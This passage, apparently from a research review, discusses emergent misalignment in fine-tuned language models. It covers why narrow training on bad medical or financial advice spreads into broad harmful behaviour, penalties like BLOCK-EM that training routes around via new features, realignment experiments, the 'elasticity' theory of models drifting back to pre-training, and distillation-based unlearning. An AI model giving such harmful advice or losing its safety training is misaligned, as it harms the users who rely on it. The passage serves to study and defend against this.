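One reader objected that language models recognise medical questions very well and could assume "medical" when in doubt. Another replied that the condition needn't fail outright. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that is only 95 percent sure has to hedge. If hedging multiplies the probability of the bad answer by 0.95, it adds about 0.05 to the loss. This version predicts that a narrow model will be less confident in its bad advice when a question seems less medical. Both this version and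 the one in which the condition fails outright are hypotheses.

A third reader argued that the narrow model's higher medical loss is expected, because training with an extra penalty usually makes the original loss worse. That is a fair point about the loss comparison, but it doesn't explain why the model becomes broadly misaligned again when the penalty is removed.

The "if medical" idea also doesn't explain why bad medical advice and contempt for women lie along the same direction in the model to begin with. Soligo and colleagues find that, for weights of the same size, the general direction affects predictions of pre-training text more than the narrow one does. But they did no pre-training experiments, and they acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures can predict how a new model will generalise.

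### Is there a loss barrier between them?

Another reader asked whether a low-loss path connects the narrow and general solutions or a barrier separates them. The researchers replied that plots might follow but gave no result.

In the reversal test, training moved from the narrow solution to the general one using only the medical data, so the medical loss can't have had a high barrier along that path. There could still be a barrier on the straight line between the two solutions, because training paths curve. The result also depends on whether the plotted loss includes the penalty. If it does, the loss must rise towards the general solution, or training would not have moved away from it.

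*Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports linear mode connectivity between models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets, and finds that models on the line between their weights stay harmful. But it compares only broadly misaligned models, so it does not answer the question about the narrow solution.

### Attempts to find or hold a better solution

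Later experiments by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, are relevant to the reversal but did not repeat it. If a less misaligned solution had a large basin of its own under the ordinary objective, some training runs should reach it. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, with different learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for runs that fitted the training data at least as well but were less broadly misaligned. The differences they found were small and shrank as they collected more test answers. They caution that the runs may all have reached the same minimum, or different minima that all produce broad misalignment.

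A penalty may also fail while it is still being applied. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) identified 20 internal features of Llama-3.1-8B that could switch misalignment on or off, and added a penalty for moving them in the harmful direction during fine-tuning. After one pass through a set of incorrect financial advice, the strongest penalty cut misaligned answers from 40 to 2.8 percent, although 12 percent of answers were incoherent. With more passes, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties.

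They traced the return of misalignment to the layer with the penalised features or the layers before it. Freezing all the later layers didn't prevent the return, but replacing the activity at the penalised layer with the original model's removed the misalignment. A new search in the same layer found more features that could control the behaviour, and penalising these as well kept misalignment lower, so training had apparently found another way to produce the behaviour.

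A KL penalty on outputs is less prone to this, because it penalises changed answers whichever features produce them. But *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that the penalty makes it harder for the model to learn harmless tasks that differ from what it would normally do. The paper also calls the defence fragile, because a little training without the penalty brings general misalignment back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu got a better balance between safety and learning the task with their feature penalty than with a KL penalty, at least in short training.

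Short experiments like these can overestimate how long a behaviour will hold.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. About 40 good examples sharply reduced the misaligned answers, and the second round of bad advice did not bring them back. At first, this seemed to show that good behaviour was far more stable than bad, and to contradict the idea that behaviour follows the current objective.

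They then noticed that the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice did make the model misaligned again, and they report that the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared. Much of the good advice's lasting effect therefore came from a superficial difference between the datasets.

Their measurements came from eight questions, and another language model judged the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that misalignment rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold. Percentages from different experiments, including the 40 percent for bad medical advice, are therefore hard to compare.

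### Do models drift back towards pre-training?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that after fine-tuning for safety or helpfulness, further fine-tuning of any kind tends to move them back towards the behaviour they learned in pre-training.

Their theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text. A model that gives a text a high probability can encode it in few bits, so a lower loss means better compression. Suppose a model learns from a large pre-training set, a smaller alignment set, and a still smaller third set that acts as the disturbance. Under their assumptions, as the third set grows, compression of the alignment set worsens faster than compression of the pre-training set by a factor of roughly

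k = size of pre-training set / size of alignment set

If pre-training used 10,000 times as much data, alignment would deteriorate 10,000 times as fast, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches more under the same force.

But the theorem describes a model trained on all three sets together. Fine-tuning normally uses only the new data, so the pre-training set no longer contributes to the loss. Ji and colleagues name another limitation, their assumption about how the data are distributed.

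They tested the theory in two ways. In the first, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning and trained each saved version on answers from another. In all 27 comparisons, training an earlier version on a later one's answers ended with a higher loss than the reverse, though the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to about 0.1. They conclude that returning a model to an earlier state is easier than moving it forward. But the two directions use different target texts, and some texts are harder for any model to predict. If later versions write less predictable answers, the losses would differ in the same way even without elasticity.

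In the second test, they fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The initial drop was also steeper in larger models and those with more pre-training.

The quadratic approximation predicts the faster fall, because a model further from the new minimum has a larger gradient. It is harder to explain why that model ends up worse, because if every displacement along a direction halves in the same number of steps, a model that starts further away stays further away unless training overshoots. This crossing is therefore the paper's best evidence for something beyond ordinary training on new data.

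It still doesn't show that the models were returning to their pre-trained behaviour, because the negative examples pushed them towards unsafe answers anyway. A better test would be to fine-tune on neutral data and then compare the model's answers one by one with the pre-trained model's. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and attributes the reversion mainly to examples with large gradients, where the aligned model's predictions differ most from the training targets. But such examples would change any model the most, whether or not it is elastic.

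Zhang and colleagues made a related comparison for emergent misalignment. All seven of their fine-tuned models scored differently from the pre-trained model on 320 questions about harmful behaviour. Across individual questions, the correlation between a fine-tuned model's scores and the pre-trained model's averaged 0.30, which accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation. The fine-tuned models keep some of the pre-trained model's behaviour, but they haven't simply returned to it.

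### Noise followed by distillation

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiment to perturbing a language model's weights enough that it needs repair, then retraining it. The researchers wanted to remove an unwanted ability so that later training wouldn't easily restore it.

Researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost the same on text in both languages. When they then trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A newly initialised model that had been through the same imitation training learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still respond very differently to further training, because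 one of them has a hidden ability in its weights.

Their method starts with a model whose unwanted ability has already been suppressed, and damages a copy of it:

w_damaged = (1 − α) w_suppressed + αβN

Here N is random noise of the kind used for starting weights, α sets how much of each old weight to discard, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the damaged model keeps 40 percent of each weight and adds 6 percent of a random starting value. Lee and colleagues then repair the damaged model by distillation, which trains it to match the undamaged model's output probabilities. They stop when it regains at least 95 percent of the undamaged model's performance on the abilities they want to keep, or after one pass through the pre-training data.

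The wanted abilities come back because distillation trains for them. The hidden ability hardly shows in the outputs that the copy imitates, so little in the training restores it. The more the weights are damaged, the longer later training takes to bring it back. This effect was noticeable at α = 0.2 in the language models, but models that had to lose multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction needed an α of about 0.55. These results fit the theory that training restores what its data constrain, although here the data include another model's full output probabilities, which are a much more detailed target than ordinary text.

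Changing α, which controls the shrinking, had a much larger effect than changing β, which controls the random part of the damage. Even β = 0, which only shrinks the weights, could work well. Shrinking leaves the direction of the weights unchanged, so it differs from the Gaussian noise used in most of the experiments on tolerance.

A model needs a lot of retraining to recover from such heavy damage. At its strongest setting, the method made the unwanted ability about as hard to relearn as if the model had never seen the relevant data, but it took 60 to 80 percent of the computation needed to train a model from scratch. With less retraining, the wanted abilities only partly returned. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version, with α = 0.25 and β = 0, to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, and distilled it on only 0.015 percent as much data as its pre-training had used.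 Hazardous knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, was 4.88 percent lower on average. Other methods balanced these two effects about as well in that experiment, and Lee and colleagues suspect that theirs did no better because the retraining was so short.
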